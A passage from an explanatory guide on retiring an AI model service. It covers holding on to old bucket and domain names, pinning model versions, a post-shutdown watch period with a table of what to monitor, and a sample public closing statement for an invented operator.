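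The invented operator can stop others from taking its old S3 bucket names by keeping the buckets. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* calls it safest to keep an old bucket indefinitely, even if it is empty. Keeping an empty bucket is compatible with erasure because it contains no data. Since March 2026, AWS has also offered names that stay reserved for one account after deletion, but customers can't rename existing buckets, so the operator still has to keep its old ones.

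The British government follows a similar rule for web addresses. Government Security Group's *Protecting public sector domains* says public bodies can let a .gov.uk address expire, because the government controls who may register one. They should keep a .com or .org.uk address indefinitely unless they are completely sure that a stranger could do no harm with it. An operator should also remove any address record that points to a cloud service before closing that service. Otherwise a stranger could claim the service's old name and receive its visitors.

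An operator that is going out of business can't keep anything indefinitely, but it could ask its cloud provider to block the names, as AWS did for almost all of the ones in the watchTowr study.

Developers who use other people's models and tools can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting an exact version by its hash. A stranger's file would not match the hash, so the download would fail. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that developers keep a checked copy in their own storage and search their code for old names, including in comments and default settings.

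### The watch period

After the last step of a shutdown, the operator should keep watching for signs of a restart. *Decommissioning assets*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to continue monitoring after they retire a system, but doesn't say for how long. For an old storage bucket, AWS suggests waiting until requests reach zero and then another 14 days, which is too short for a job that runs once a quarter.

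The watch should last longer than the longest interval between scheduled jobs, and at least until the last backup expires. For the invented operator, 120 days is long enough for both. Some items need a longer watch. For example, the wipe command for the hotel chain's phone in a drawer could stay pending until February 2028.

| What to watch | How long | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked and expired credentials | To day 120 | A service accepts one, or someone has used one to create a new credential |
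| Commands that start machines | To day 120 | A machine loads the old weights or a file made from them |
| Restored databases | After every restore, to day 120 | A deleted profile, the dummy profile or a cancelled schedule appears |
| Old web addresses and bucket names | Indefinitely | An address returns a file or an answer from the model, or a name changes owner |
| Network routes to customers and outside services | To day 120 | Traffic passes along a route that the operator closed |
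| Network routes out of the weights archive | As long as the archive exists | Any transfer that the key holders did not approve |

A network route here means a permitted path between two systems, such as the firewall rule that lets agents reach a restaurant's booking service. The operator should close each route and record any later attempts to use it.

Refused attempts to reach the system are normal, because forgotten programs and phones that come back online will keep trying to connect. A refused attempt from an unknown source still deserves attention, since it may reveal something the inventory missed. If an attempt is accepted, part of the shutdown has failed. The operator then has to stop that part of the system again, correct the public statement and start a new watch period for that part. Finding an unlisted copy of the weights also reopens the shutdown, even if nobody has run the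 copy.

A week without alerts may only mean that the alerting system is broken, so the operator should test it regularly, for example by trying a revoked test key and checking that somebody receives the alert.

### A model closing statement

The operator can publish its statement on 1 March with the later dates as promises, then replace each promise with a result as its date passes. The final version, issued on 30 June 2027, might begin:

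"We have retired our 70-billion-parameter model. By 31 March we had deleted 23 of our 24 copies of the weights. We keep the last copy and the 6 variants in a sealed archive, which any three of five key holders can open. We trained these weights partly on users' conversations and have not removed what the model learned from them."

The rest of the statement is a table. It assumes that the backup storage has no recovery period.

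| Part | End state | Deadline | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running work | Halt | 1 March, 13:35 UTC (95 minutes) | Process lists and GPU power readings from all three regions; credential expiry log | Whether anything ran on machines missing from our inventory |
| Licensed phones | Withdrawal | 15 March (day 14) | No licence renewals after noon on 1 March; test phones could not load the model | Phones with altered clocks; readable copies that someone had already extracted |
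| Live profiles | Retirement: deleted from the live database but still in backups | 31 March (day 30) | Deletion log; a search for all 1,000,000 account numbers found none | Exports and test copies that staff may have made |
| Backups | Erasure of the stored profiles | 29 June (day 120) | Expiry log; a failed attempt to restore | When our storage provider will remove its last copies, possibly as late as 26 December |
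| Customer-held copies | Erasure, according to the hospital group | 31 March, 30 days after notice | The group's certificate of 20 March; we have not inspected its servers | Copies in the group's backups or with its staff |
| Anything published | Withdrawal of our own downloads only | 1 March for our site; none for other people's copies | Our download address returns an error | Who has copies of our tools, and whether anyone has trained a model on our system's answers |

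Most of this evidence comes from the operator's own records, so the statement should identify the rows an independent auditor has checked. It should also name the person responsible for it and give an address where anyone who finds a surviving copy can report it. The operator has to keep that address working indefinitely too.
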